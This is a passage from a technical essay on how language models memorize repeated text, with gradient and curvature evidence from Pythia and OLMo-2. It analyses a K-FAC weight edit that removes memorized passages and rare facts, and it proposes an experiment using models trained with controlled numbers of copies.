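| Recited | More than 5 | Yes | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | 5 or fewer | Yes | About 0.25 | Near zero |
| Control, duplicated | More than 5 | No | About 0.18 | Near zero |
| Control | 5 or fewer | No | About 0.18 | Near zero |

Recited sequences also had the highest sensitivity. Recollected ones had lower sensitivity late in training.

Eichin and colleagues conclude that the rest of the training data keeps overwriting recited text, so the model needs further copies to restore it. Recollected text needs few copies because other updates hardly affect it. Weight decay also worked against recited text more than against recollected text. Experiments by Wei and colleagues fit this account. When they inserted passages only during the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter,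 it had memorized more than when the passages were spaced evenly through training.

The study measured gradients, not curvature, but its results are relevant to both parts of the averaging argument. The first part is that the loss on a single memorized example has high curvature with respect to the weights. When a model is confident, an example's curvature is much larger than its squared gradient. Recited text has the largest gradients even though the model predicts it well, so its curvature is probably high too. This is more direct evidence than input curvature because it concerns the weights. It is not conclusive, because a sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, which can reinforce each other and make the total large even if no single token has high curvature.

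The second part is that other examples do not use the direction, and here recited text fits poorly. If no other example were sensitive to a passage's directions, the other data would exert no push along them. A negative alignment means that other examples do push, against the memory. Their gradients partly cancel those of the passage, but their curvatures add to the average. (The inference is approximate, because the method rescales each weight's update as the Adam optimizer does.)

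Recollected text fits the second part better. Its gradient is nearly at right angles to the update from the other data, as it would be if the passage had private directions. But the same is true of the controls, which the model has not memorized, so a right angle alone does not show that a passage is memorized. The update is also an average over many sequences. If half of their gradients point one way along a direction and the other half are equally strong but point the opposite way, they cancel in the average, even though the loss is steep along that direction for every sequence.

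Curvature could also cause forgetting where gradients do not conflict, because a step along a curved direction raises the loss even if the slope there is zero. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* found signs of this in a Pythia model with 70 million weights that was fine-tuned on narrow data and then trained on ordinary data again. The larger the share of narrow data during fine-tuning, the more sharply the loss on that data curved along the direction of the later updates. The loss on recollected text must therefore curve little along the directions of later updates, or those updates must be small. It could still curve sharply in other directions.

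Recited sequences also aligned with one another throughout training, so their directions overlap, which makes the loss steeper along the part they share. This overlap would help explain how one edit can remove passages that nobody listed.

A further experiment suggests that recited and recollected sequences depend on some of the same parts of the model. Setting the weights of one attention head in the first layer to zero left the model able to reproduce only five recited sequences and one recollected sequence, and raised its loss on the controls by about 0.25. No single head had this effect in the models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

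### Which repeated text the OLMo-2 edit removed

If dilution explains why the K-FAC edit works, the edit should remove rare content before frequent content. The clearest sign of this comes from tests of facts rather than recited passages. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation and found that the edit lowered average accuracy from 74.9% to 64.4%. Accuracy on the most frequent kinds, such as the largest city of a country, changed by only a few points. On the rarest, such as the chief executive of a company, it fell by up to 78% relative to its original level.

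The order of the relations is only a rough guide to frequency. Merullo and colleagues ranked them by how readily an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, had learned a simple linear rule for each. Companies also change their chief executives, so the training text is less consistent about them than about cities. A model probably learns rare facts less firmly too, so almost any damage to the model could remove them first. Applying the SVD edit to the same relations would help separate these explanations. If it removed rare facts just as selectively, the pattern would not depend on curvature.

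The results for recited passages are less clear. After the K-FAC edit, the 7B model still completed 16.1% of the famous quotations but only 3.4% of the web passages. Quotations are probably more widely copied, but the two percentages do not measure the effect of frequency, because a quotation required only eight correct tokens and a web passage required 48. If every token had the same independent chance of surviving, a survival rate of 3.4% over 48 tokens would correspond to 57% over eight. By this rough measure, the edit damaged the quotations more than the web passages, although errors in real text are not independent.

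Merullo and colleagues also print about 20 continuations from each model. The edited 7B model still reproduced the preamble to the United States Constitution and a verse about a pearl from the Gospel of Matthew. It no longer reproduced the witches' chant from *Macbeth* or the standard description of "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that printers use. It gave another verse of Matthew in a modern translation instead of the King James version, which a test for exact matches counts as forgotten. The edited 1B model also reproduced the preamble, but it changed the family's home at the start of the first Harry Potter book to Barnsley.

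All of these texts are common online, but not all of them survived. The preamble may have survived because it has far more copies than the rest, but Merullo and colleagues don't report how many copies any of the texts has. A simple first test would be to count the copies of all 512 quotations in the public training data. If dilution is the explanation, the surviving quotations should have more copies than the lost ones, even among quotations that the unedited model predicted with equal confidence.

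### Measuring curvature at set numbers of copies

A stronger test would insert passages a set number of times and measure the weight curvature along their directions. Researchers have come close to this with image generators. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with eight images repeated at each of eight levels, from 2 to 800 copies, and compared it with a model trained without duplicates. About a third of the first model's generated images were copies of the repeated ones. The experiment measured how stable each image was when the model processed it repeatedly, which concerns the inputs rather than the weights. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) also measured curvature in the inputs rather than the weights. In its two-dimensional example, this curvature kept rising during training at a duplicated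 point but soon levelled off at an ordinary one.

For language models, the most expensive part of the experiment is already done. Wei and colleagues have released their models, data and checkpoints. They assigned each passage at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, so differences between these groups cannot come from the kind of text. The measurement could proceed as follows:

1. For each passage, find the weight direction along which that passage alone has the highest curvature, using labels sampled from the model.
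2. Measure the passage's curvature along this direction, both with and without the effect of the model's confidence.
3. Measure the average curvature of ordinary text along the same direction.
4. Combine the two, weighting each by its known share of the training data.

The last step avoids the sampling problem. If a passage appears 256 times in the smaller corpus, only about one in 20 random samples of 20 million tokens would contain it.

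The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Curvature of the passage alone | Average curvature along its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution of a private direction | About the same at every number of copies | Rises in proportion to the copies |
| Saturation | Falls as the copies increase | Rises slowly or not at all |
| A direction shared with other text | No fixed pattern | High even with one copy, mostly because of ordinary text |

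The two corpus sizes provide a check because the same number of copies makes up only a fifth as large a share of the larger corpus. Models that received the insertions early or late in training would help separate the number of copies from the strength of the memory. One could then apply the K-FAC edit and see which passages it removes first.

Loss would be a better measure for this than exact recitation, because it responds to fewer copies. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies lowered the loss detectably, but exact recitation did not increase until there were 16. These models may therefore recite few passages with five or fewer copies, the group that best fits the idea of private directions. Finding enough such passages might take a larger model, or a search through Pythia's quarter of a million recollected sequences.
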